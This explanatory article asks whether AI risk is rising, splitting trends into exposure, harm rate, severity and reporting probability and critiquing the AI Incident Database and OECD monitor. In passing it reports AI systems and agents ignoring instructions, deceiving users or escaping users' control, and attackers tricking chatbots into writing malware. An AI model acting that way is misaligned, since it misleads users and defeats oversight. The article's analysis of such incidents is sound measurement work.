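# Is AI Risk Rising? Separating Hazards, Exposure and Severity

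## What "AI risk is rising" can mean

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or the side effects of ordinary use. People who say that this risk is rising often point to the AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020. Its editors collect cases, mostly from news coverage, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Until 2022 the yearly figure had stayed under 100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds a "consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents" in both this database and a second one.

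Headline writers tend to treat more reports as evidence of more risk. The headline of The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) also mentions "growing risks", but the news was a rise in reports. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project that gathers accounts of AI systems ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control, had logged more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June.

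Others interpret similar figures differently. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* takes the rise from 233 to 362 as a sign that AI systems are now present in more places. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny. The OECD, which runs the second database, says that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

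Even with perfect records, "AI risk is rising" could mean at least four things. AI systems may have become able to do more dangerous things, such as finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. More people may be encountering these systems, or encountering them more often. Each use may have become more likely to go wrong. Or each failure may do more harm than it used to.

A yearly count of incidents reflects these four very unevenly. It goes up with wider use even if the systems are getting safer. A new dangerous capability doesn't affect it until somebody is hurt or nearly hurt. It also doesn't rise when failures become more severe, because a death and a passing embarrassment each add one to the total.

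### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers separate such things with a standard formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, which appears at the top of PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page. The hazard is the source of possible harm, the exposure is the people and property it could reach, and the vulnerability is how easily they are harmed.

For a river that floods, the hazard is the flood itself, with its height and frequency. The exposure is everyone and everything on the flood plain. The vulnerability lies in weak houses or the lack of a warning system. If a town builds 500 new houses on the plain, flood risk rises even though the river behaves as before. If the owners then raise the houses on stilts, risk falls, again without any change in the river. Someone who only counted flooded homes might attribute both changes to the weather.

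Actual disaster risk can also be separated into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. According to PreventionWeb, several countries have cut deaths from floods and tropical cyclones by becoming less vulnerable, meaning better able to absorb and recover from them. For drought, an analysis on the same page found that hazard was the main driver of risk overall, but exposure and vulnerability contributed more in the countries where risk was increasing.

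Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the formula to AI and warned that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Hazard has no unit, so the terms can't literally be multiplied. The sign means that each part's effect on the risk depends on the others. A flood on an empty plain threatens no one, and neither does a dangerous model that its developer keeps switched off. In their driving example, going slower reduces the hazard, taking safer roads reduces the exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces the vulnerability.

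Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, use the scheme to explain why very different AI systems can all be high-risk. Software that manages road traffic or a water supply is risky because of the hazard, since a malfunction can directly endanger lives. The same is true of a tool that predicts reoffending for a court, where bias can lead to unjustified detention. The recommender systems of large online platforms pose a fairly low hazard, but their risk is high because so many people are exposed to them. A "very large" platform in European Union law has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Robots and software for schools or elderly care may be reliable and rare but still call for caution because of who uses them.

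This matters for how governments regulate AI. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier systems, and amendments in June 2023 added recommender systems to the draft list of high-risk systems. Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti (2026) argue in the lecture *AI-Related Risk* that the addition makes sense given people's exposure to these systems, but that the hazard alone gives little reason for it. They make the same point about deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), which may look like a limited risk until very many people see them.

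The three parts also affect each other. Schiaffonati and her co-authors describe an insulin pump with an AI glucose monitor trained on one patient. If the patient develops a new illness that alters their glucose levels, the monitor may misjudge them and the pump may give the wrong dose. A patient who has come to rely on the device is also less likely to notice, so a change in how they use it has made them more vulnerable to its errors. Nobody can therefore assess the risk from the model alone. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, also notes that risk may change with the conditions of deployment.

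### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

An older definition starts from questions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, were writing amid public arguments over nuclear power. They held that a risk analysis answers three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets:

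R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They define a hazard as the same list without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, an AI system that can write working malware is a hazard even before anyone asks it to.

People often shorten this definition to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million both have an expected death toll of one, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the entire curve, which gives the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. *CENTRY* defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which makes the two cases equally risky. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which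 *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI, calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity without specifying how to combine them.

The choice matters for any claim about a trend. Small frauds might become more common while the chance of a very large disaster falls, or the reverse. Whether risk as a whole has risen would then depend on how one weighs small harms against very large ones.

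Kaplan and Garrick also held that risk depends on what the observer knows. In a case from Los Angeles, someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Before he knew about the snake, he would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in. Some claims that AI risk is rising also reflect a change in knowledge. When testers discover that a model released last year can do something dangerous, their estimate of the risk goes up even though the model hasn't changed.

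### What a "hazard count" counts

Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. "Harm" is also confused with these terms. Examples published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute include a Microsoft taxonomy that lists inadequate fail-safes as a harm, even though a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else fails.

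A claim that AI hazards have multiplied can refer to several different counts. Suppose that no AI model could guide a novice through breaking into a company's network, and that five companies then each release one that can. The number of dangerous capabilities has risen by one, and the number of systems with a dangerous capability by five. If nobody has yet used one to attempt a break-in, the number of recorded hazard events has not changed. Researchers can also count the hazards that other researchers have named. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 published taxonomies, and that total can grow simply because researchers publish more taxonomies.

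Counts of hazard events follow a separate definition. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an "AI incident" as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident, including a near miss. A driverless car running a red light at an empty crossing is therefore a hazard under the OECD definition, but the AI Incident Database, which accepts cases of near harm, could log it as an incident.

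Loose wording can make such logs sound worse than they are. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. His headline, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), includes the word "toll", which people normally use for casualties. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, though Marcus reasonably asked about the others.

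To avoid these confusions, "hazard" here always means a source of possible harm, and "hazard event" means an occurrence of the OECD's kind. Exposure also needs a small adjustment. Disaster researchers count the people and buildings in the danger zone, but for AI it is more useful to count the opportunities for harm to occur. The main terms are these, with driverless cars as the example:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
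|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A capability or tendency of an AI system that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet hurt anyone | A tendency to misjudge cyclists |
| Exposure | The amount of opportunity for a given harm to occur | Miles driven |
| Vulnerability | How easily the people or systems exposed come to harm | Cyclists riding without helmets |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system is implicated in actual harm or, in some databases, near harm | A collision |
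| Harm rate | Harmful events divided by exposure | Collisions per million miles |
| Severity | The harm done by one incident | Deaths or repair costs in one collision |

### Four questions about risk

Even with the terms settled, people who ask whether AI risk is rising want to know different things. A passenger getting into a driverless taxi cares about the risk of that ride. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening has more reason to ask about their risk over a year, which depends on how often they use it and how safe each conversation is. A health ministry wants to know the total harm across the population, which is roughly the number of harmful events times the average harm per event. Some people mainly want to know the chance of a catastrophe.

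AI risk can fall by one measure while rising by another, as an invented example shows. In the first year, a million people each use an AI system ten times, and 100 of those 10 million uses end in harm. In the second year, the system is twice as safe per use, but two million people each use it 30 times. That makes 60 million uses and, at the lower rate, 300 harmful events. The risk per use has halved, but the average user's yearly risk has risen by half, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. If the events are as severe on average as before, total harm has tripled.

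None of those numbers measures the risk of catastrophe. The OECD's paper reserves the term "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They accept that a system can be reliable enough when the risks are ordinary, but not when they are existential, because a single failure would be permanent. A record of small harms is a poor guide to such events, which may be unprecedented and may have quite different causes.

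Researchers disagree about whether that chance can be quantified. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. When data are short, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". They would also add a category for scenarios nobody has thought of and ask what evidence bears on its likelihood. Zanotti and colleagues are more doubtful, especially about general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whose uses are too open-ended to list. They argue that one can foresee somebody tricking a chatbot into writing malware, but that it is unclear how to assign a probability to this before the system is in wide use.

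Under both positions, the claim that catastrophe is becoming more likely rests on judgement, since there is no frequency to look up. The advantage of Kaplan and Garrick's approach is that anyone making the claim must say what changed their mind. It might be a new capability, wider access to an old one, or weaker safeguards, and each needs different evidence.

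## Dividing a trend into exposure, harm rate, severity and reporting

For harms that happen often enough to count, arithmetic can narrow down what has changed. The total harm in a year, H, is the product of three numbers:

H = E × r × s

E is the exposure, r the harm rate and s the average severity. Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year, 10 uses in every million end in harm, and each harmful event costs $1,000 on average. That makes 100 harmful events and a total harm of $100,000.

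The equation is true by definition. It multiplies uses by events per use and by harm per event, so uses and events cancel out, leaving total harm. Other fields have similar equations. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, splits the number of people injured on the roads into the amount of traffic, accidents per unit of traffic and people injured per accident. Banks do much the same for loans. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) starts from an expected loss made up of exposure at default, probability of default and loss if default happens.

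Nilsson complained that analysts often calculate a risk but leave out the exposure behind it. He wrote that a death count alone normally doesn't indicate which safety measures would work best. Better trains might reduce road traffic, while safer junctions reduce accidents per kilometre and seatbelts reduce injuries per accident.

AI systems cause many kinds of harm, so the full equation is a sum with one term for each kind, k:

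H = Σₖ Eₖ × rₖ × sₖ

Exposure to fraud might be measured in attempted scams, while exposure to car crashes is measured in miles driven. Adding the two harms together requires a common unit of severity. There is no agreed way to weigh a stolen pension against a broken leg, so looking at one kind of harm at a time is usually more informative.

An incident database doesn't measure H. Its yearly count, N, is

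N = q × E × r

where q is the reporting probability. If the editors hear of a quarter of the 100 events above, N is 25. Severity is missing from this equation, though it can affect q. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events. They separate reporting, exposure and harm per exposure in the same way, and classify trends by whether the last two are rising or falling.

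Both equations hold for any unit of exposure, so the analyst has to choose a unit that suits the question. For instance, a full bus can look quite different when crashes are counted per passenger-kilometre rather than per vehicle-kilometre. Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to choose the unit before they look at any data, by filling in a template: among these people or systems, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in this period?

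### Splitting a change with logarithms

Suppose that in the second year people use the system three times as much, the harm rate falls by 40%, the average event costs 20% more, and the database records 35% of events instead of 25%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, E | 10 million uses | 30 million uses | 3 | +1.099 |
| Harm rate, r | 10 per million | 6 per million | 0.6 | −0.511 |
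| Average severity, s | $1,000 | $1,200 | 1.2 | +0.182 |
| Total harm, H | $100,000 | $216,000 | 2.16 | +0.770 |
| Reporting probability, q | 25% | 35% | 1.4 | +0.336 |
| Reported count, N | 25 | 63 | 2.52 | +0.924 |

Each use of the system has become safer. The expected harm per use has fallen from 1 cent to 0.72 cents, even though harmful events have become costlier. Total harm has still more than doubled because people use the system so much more. The rise in reports from 25 to 63 therefore doesn't mean that the system has become two and a half times as dangerous.

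The last column shows how much each factor contributed. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the ratios multiply but their logarithms add:

ln(H₂/H₁) = ln(E₂/E₁) + ln(r₂/r₁) + ln(s₂/s₁)

Wider use added 1.099, more than the whole rise of 0.770. The lower harm rate subtracted 0.511, and higher severity added 0.182. For the reported count, replacing severity with reporting (0.336) gives a rise of 0.336 + 1.099 − 0.511 = 0.924.

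The $116,000 rise is harder to split because the answer depends on the order of the changes. If use triples first, it adds $200,000 to the original $100,000. If the harm rate and severity change first, total harm drops to $72,000, and tripling use then adds only $144,000. A common solution is the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), which divides the rise in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio by which each factor changed. It assigns +$165,480 to exposure, −$76,940 to the harm rate and +$27,460 to severity, which add up to exactly $116,000. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026) applies the method to energy use per person, adding up the results across sectors and US states, again with no remainder.

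This split is only a way of accounting for the change in harm. If use had stayed flat, the equation shows that harm would have been $144,000 lower, not the $165,480 that the split assigns to exposure. Expressing the contributions as percentages of the total change is also unwise when the factors nearly cancel. If use doubles and the harm rate halves, total harm doesn't change, so those percentages are meaningless.

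Small annual growth rates work almost like logarithms, so the rates of factors that are multiplied together can be added. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, provides an example. Carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.9% a year between 1970 and 2004. Population grew by 1.6% a year and GDP per person by 1.8%, while the energy used per unit of GDP fell by 1.2% and the carbon dioxide per unit of energy by 0.2%. These four rates add up to 2.0%, which matches the growth in emissions apart from rounding. Emissions grew by about 90% over the period even though each dollar of output produced less carbon dioxide.

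A database that misses most events can still show the right trend if it misses the same share every year. If q had stayed at 25% in the invented example, the count would have risen by 80%, from 25 to 45, the same percentage as the rise in actual events from 100 to 180. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods.

Errors that differ from year to year don't cancel when two years are compared. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty as a factor by which an estimate could be too high or too low. If this factor is two for each year's total harm and the errors are independent, the ratio between the years could be off by a factor of about 2.7. A measured rise of 2.16 times would then be compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a nearly sixfold rise.

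Chance also matters when events are rare. Nilsson treats accidents as following a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected number. With 100 expected events, chance alone will typically move the count by about 10 either way. With four, it will typically move the count by about two, so a jump from four to six is weak evidence of a real increase.

### When the mix of uses changes

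An average harm rate can rise even when every kind of use is getting safer. Suppose people use AI for ordinary chats and for agent runs, which are riskier, and developers halve the harm rate of both between the first year and the second. The average can still rise if agent runs make up a much larger share of use in the second year.

| | Uses, year 1 | Events per million | Events | Uses, year 2 | Events per million | Events |
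|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 99 million | 1 | 99 | 160 million | 0.5 | 80 |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 20 | 20 | 40 million | 10 | 400 |
| All uses | 100 million | 1.19 | 119 | 200 million | 2.4 | 480 |

The overall rate has doubled, from 1.19 to 2.4 events per million uses, because agent runs grew from 1% of all use to 20%. This is a composition effect, and the reversal, in which every group moves one way and the total moves the other, is called Simpson's paradox.

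In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed the standard remedy while comparing death rates between populations with different mixes of ages. An older population can have a higher death rate even if its members are healthier at every age. Kitagawa's method divides the difference between two overall rates into a part due to different death rates at each age and a part due to different mixes of ages.

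The rate part is the change in each use's harm rate times its average share of all use over the two years, summed across both uses. That gives −0.5 × 0.895 for chats plus −10 × 0.105 for agent runs, or about −1.50. The mix part is the change in each use's share times its average harm rate, again summed. That gives −0.19 × 0.75 for chats plus 0.19 × 15 for agent runs, or about +2.71. The two parts add up to +1.21, the full rise in the overall rate from 1.19 to 2.4. If the mix had stayed as it was in the first year, the overall rate would have halved to about 0.6.

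Even with a composition effect, the rise in harmful events is real, from 119 in the first year to 480 in the second. The risk per use has halved for someone who only chats, but it has risen from 1 in a million to 10 in a million for someone who has switched from chats to agent runs.

The result also depends on how finely usage is categorized. If agents shifted during the year from tidying spreadsheets to moving money, the harm rate per agent run could rise even if neither task became less safe. An analyst who put all agent runs in one category would mistake that shift for a decline in safety. Usage data rarely come in fine enough categories to rule this out.

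### Where a new capability enters

Hazard has no symbol of its own in these equations, so a new capability affects the total through the other variables. A model that is better at finding software flaws might raise the harm rate if more attempted break-ins succeed, or the severity if intruders get further into each network. It might also make a new kind of harm possible, which adds a term to the sum. Vulnerability affects r and s as well, because the same model does less damage to companies that update their software promptly.

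The new term is zero while exposure is zero. Suppose a developer has built a model with a new dangerous capability but hasn't let anyone use it. If 50 of every million uses would end in harm, at an average cost of $10,000, the capability adds nothing to this year's total. If people then use the model 2 million times next year, it adds 100 events and $1 million. A year with no recorded harm is therefore a poor guide to the next, because a release can create a lot of exposure within days. Use inside the company also counts as exposure, so a model can do harm before its release.

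Logarithms don't help with an entirely new harm. If losses rise from zero to $1 million, the ratio has no logarithm, so an analyst has to report the new harm as a separate addition.

### When one factor affects another

In the examples so far, each factor changes on its own, but in practice the factors often affect each other. The equation still describes what happened, but it becomes a poor guide to what would have happened if one factor had stayed the same. Nilsson's main example is speed. When drivers go faster, they have more accidents and the accidents are worse, so both r and s rise.

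Averages can also mislead when the factors are correlated. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a formula that US officials used to decide which sites to protect against terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations between its three factors.

Suppose half of all uses of an AI system cause 10 events per million uses at $10,000 each, and the other half cause 2 per million at $1,000 each. The average harm rate is 6 per million and the average of the two costs is $5,500, which multiply to $33,000 of harm per million uses. The true figure is $51,000, because the more costly events are also more frequent. The equation gives the right answer only if s is the average over incidents, here $8,500. This mistake is easy to make when the harm rate comes from one source and a typical cost from another.

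Another kind of dependence arises when many organisations use the same model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI harms can spread through connected systems and grow as they spread. Failures can also coincide without spreading. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run different diagnostic software, and each program fails on one day in 1,000. On a typical day, about one hospital has a problem, and it can send patients to neighbouring hospitals.

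If all 1,000 hospitals instead rely on one equally reliable model, they lose the same number of hospital-days on average, but they lose them all at once, about every three years, with no neighbour to send patients to. Exposure and the failure rate per hospital haven't changed, but severity has risen because the hospitals all share one model. An analyst may miss this by logging each hospital separately instead of logging the outage as a single incident, which would show that outages are now much rarer and much more severe.

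Attackers are a harder case because they choose when and where to act. Unlike earthquakes and tornadoes, they can study the defences first, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. A patient attacker waits until success is nearly certain, and so makes fewer attempts than an impatient one but succeeds in a larger share of them. If attackers became more patient, the number of attempts would fall and the success rate would rise, even if neither their tools nor the defences had changed.

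Brown and Cox also give an example of a defender's choice. An attacker will use either plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one chosen plan, or to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker uses. A defender using a conventional analysis would predict plan B and protect only against that plan.

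But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. The attacker then has a 40% chance of choosing A. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. The defender estimated the chances of success correctly but wrongly treated the attacker's choice as fixed.

The same problem affects AI misuse. Each attempt to trick a chatbot into helping with a crime can teach the attacker something, and a trick that works may soon spread widely. Greater exposure then raises the harm rate. Exposure is also hard to measure, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed ones go unreported. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

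Investigators who can't separate E from r may still be able to estimate the number of successful attacks (E × r) and the average loss from each. They could then tell whether losses were growing because more attacks were succeeding or because each success cost more, but not whether attackers were trying more often or getting better at it.

After a well-publicised failure, the developer may fix the fault, which lowers the harm rate r, and journalists may look for similar cases, which raises the reporting rate q. Reports can then increase while the system becomes safer. If wide use revealed the fault, the growth in exposure also helped lower the harm rate, and restricting use would have delayed the repair.

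Yearly figures can hide changes within the year. If a fault triples the harm rate from January through June and is then completely fixed, the average for the year is twice the old rate. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which compares one period with another, can't detect a spike that reverses within a period. Monthly figures would show the spike if each month had enough events.

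### Losses from natural disasters

Researchers have argued for decades about how much of the rise in natural disaster losses comes from worse hazards and how much from more property in their way. *Resilience Pays* (2025), a report from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), puts average direct losses at $70–80 billion a year between 1970 and 2000 and $180–200 billion a year between 2001 and 2020. These figures are adjusted for inflation, according to IISD's *GAR 2025 Leverages Resilience to Break the Cycle of Shocks*, so losses more than doubled in real terms.

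According to UNDRR, the earthquake hazard isn't getting stronger, and risk is rising mainly because people keep putting up unsafe buildings in earthquake zones. Trends in storm and flood risk are harder to explain, because a warming climate may be changing the hazard as well.

The usual method is normalisation, which estimates what a past disaster would cost if it struck today. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock, in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, give a formula for hurricanes that multiplies the damage at the time by the growth since then in prices, the population of the affected counties and real wealth per person. If a storm did $10 million of damage long ago, and prices have since risen tenfold, the local population twentyfold and real wealth per person fivefold, its normalised damage is $10 billion.

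The adjustment for population is especially large in the places that hurricanes hit. Florida had about 41 times as many people in 2020 as in 1900, while the US as a whole had 4.3 times as many. If normalised damage still rises over time, something other than prices, population and wealth must be responsible.

Most normalisation studies find that growing exposure explains most of the increase. *On the relation between weather-related disaster impacts, vulnerability and climate change* (2014) found this for both economic losses and the number of people affected, although trends varied a lot by region and type of event. *Economic 'normalisation' of disaster losses 1998–2020* (2020) reviewed 54 studies and found little evidence that human-caused climate change contributed to the rise in global losses.

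Willoughby and colleagues dispute this for US hurricanes. They calculate that normalised damage has grown by about 1% a year since 1900, more than tripling, and call the increase "substantially, but not entirely, attributable to climate change". They also criticise the data behind an influential finding of no trend. For example, that dataset lists $82 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, while the National Hurricane Center's best estimate is $125 billion. Underestimating damage from recent storms makes an upward trend harder to detect.

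The climate researcher Aslak Grinsted and his colleagues also found an increase, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Climate change resulting in bigger and more destructive hurricanes in the USA*. They converted each hurricane's damage into an equivalent area of total destruction, and concluded that statistical uncertainty in the usual method had obscured the trend.

Reporting affects even hurricane records. Willoughby and colleagues count an average of 5.75 damaging storms per five years before 1940 and 13.47 after. Part of the difference may be real, but small storms are scarce in the early records, which suggests that many went unrecorded. A trend line through the damage from individual storms slopes downwards because the later records include so many more minor ones. Willoughby and colleagues therefore added up the damage in five-year blocks, where the missing storms matter much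 less because they make up only a small part of each total. An AI incident database that began to log more minor cases would show the same false decline in average severity.

Even if the upward trend is real, its cause is still debatable. Atlantic hurricanes may also follow a natural cycle lasting several decades, which has been in its active phase for all of this century so far. Willoughby and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing this century with only the active phases of the last one, and found that the most damaging storms have struck twice as often this century. Some climate scientists doubt that the cycle exists.

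The hurricane formula also doesn't adjust for vulnerability. The 2020 review notes that development typically increases exposure but reduces vulnerability, for instance through sturdier buildings. Flat normalised losses could therefore mean that storms haven't become worse, or that they have but better construction has offset the effect. The review suggests comparing the results with weather records, because an unbiased normalisation should follow the trend in the storms themselves. Bouwer, a climate researcher in Germany, expects exposure to keep pushing risk up and climate change to matter more in future, but thinks attributing losses to greenhouse gas emissions will remain difficult.

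## Incident databases and why their counts rise

A harmful event has to pass several filters before it appears in an incident database, and Mengesha and colleagues list six. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

When a bank's AI system wrongly refuses a customer, the case can enter an incident database only if someone detects the error, which is hard because a wrongful refusal looks like any other. They then have to attribute it to the AI rather than to a clerk or an ordinary bank rule. Someone must record what happened and keep the record, which must then reach a person willing to disclose it, and the bank has little reason to do so. If a local newspaper runs the story, the database's editors or software still have to pick it up. The story also has to fit the database's scope, and an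 article about a general pattern of refusals may not describe a specific enough event.

The pass rates multiply, so if 80% of the events reaching each filter got through it, only 26% would get through all six. The share of events that gets through all six is the reporting probability, q.

When a driverless car kills someone, the police and a regulator investigate, and reporters follow the case. Mengesha and colleagues rank such crashes, along with shocking chatbot replies that go viral, among the events most likely to enter a database. They give a moderate chance to bias cases that reach court and to terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep secret. The credit-scoring case has a low chance, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and the bank may replace the software before anyone identifies the problem.

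Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Its records all come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that technical failures can also go unreported, because journalists prefer stories that are new, emotive or deadly and seldom cover an AI agent that quietly ignores an instruction.

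### How the two main databases work

Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. The editors accept alleged harms as well as proven ones, so a lawsuit can be enough for inclusion.

Most submissions come from a few people. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions (84%), an average of about 40 each. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically. The count could change noticeably if a handful of them lost interest or became keener.

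The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software to compile its entries. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model removes the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model compares the group with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor to check whether they describe the same event.

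| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Submissions, mostly news articles | News articles, grouped automatically |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incidents) or plausible harm (hazards) |
| Total in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD's combined total of 14,530 was about ten times the other database's, though both probably draw on much the same news. The gap comes largely from which reports they accept and how they divide them into entries.

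In November 2024, the OECD also replaced the older machine-learning techniques it used to sort entries, and it has been re-sorting the earlier entries with the new techniques. Until it finishes, a jump in the series around that date could come from the change in techniques.

### One entry, one event?

The OECD monitor's software adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A teenager's death in March, the parents' lawsuit in August and a settlement the next year could therefore count as three incidents.

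Many cases can also share a single entry. In March 2026 newspapers covered a study of nearly 700 cases in which chatbots and AI agents had ignored instructions or deceived their users. The monitor has one entry for all of them, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. The language model classified 14 of the entry's 15 articles as describing actual harm and the other as describing only a possible harm, although all 15 were about the same study.

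The OECD monitor also recorded the Loss of Control Observatory's count of more than 300 cases in July 2026 as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. About 1,000 cases therefore added two entries to the monitor's total, though any case that made the news individually could also have its own entry.

Human editors face the same difficulty. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who work on the AI Incident Database, report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some patterns of harm are too ambiguous to index easily. In summer 2026 the database's editors created separate entries for two Florida families to whom scammers had sent fake pictures of their missing dogs, but a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

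Part of the trouble is that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Their own definition includes near misses, but they don't claim that it is precise enough to apply as it stands.

The choice can greatly change a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or composite stories, which describe a general problem rather than a particular event. After removing these, the researchers were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

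They also searched the AI Incident Database, this time estimating how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The number of entries rose from two to 12, while the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase in conversations came from two composite entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

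Combining databases requires a lot of cleaning. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from the two databases and a third, the AIAAIC Repository, without removing entries that appear in more than one. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to discard OECD entries without actual harm and to merge records of the same event, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Only 6,129 of those came from the OECD monitor alone, which by then held about 17,000 entries. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers told the models to keep records separate when a match was uncertain.

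### The latest counts

The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, its latest full year. This count is provisional and has already risen from 346. Editors file each incident under the date it happened, so a year's total keeps growing long after the year ends.

Among incidents with both dates known, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median delay of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed the incident. For a quarter of them, the delay was more than 485 days. Databases had had less time to add incidents from 2025 than from 2024, so the 55% rise between the two years may understate the growth in recorded incidents.

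Editors added 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July. The second count is 36% higher, but these entries include many older events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat clusters in the second batch as a measure of how often harms occurred. Atherton had searched the local press in Kosovo and worked backwards after seeing reports of fake videos around the country's election. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. For the February–April batch, Atherton had searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans and found scam videos from as far back as 2023.

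Such searches make the database more complete, and they correct its bias towards English-language news. They also raise the count without any change in how often AI harms people.

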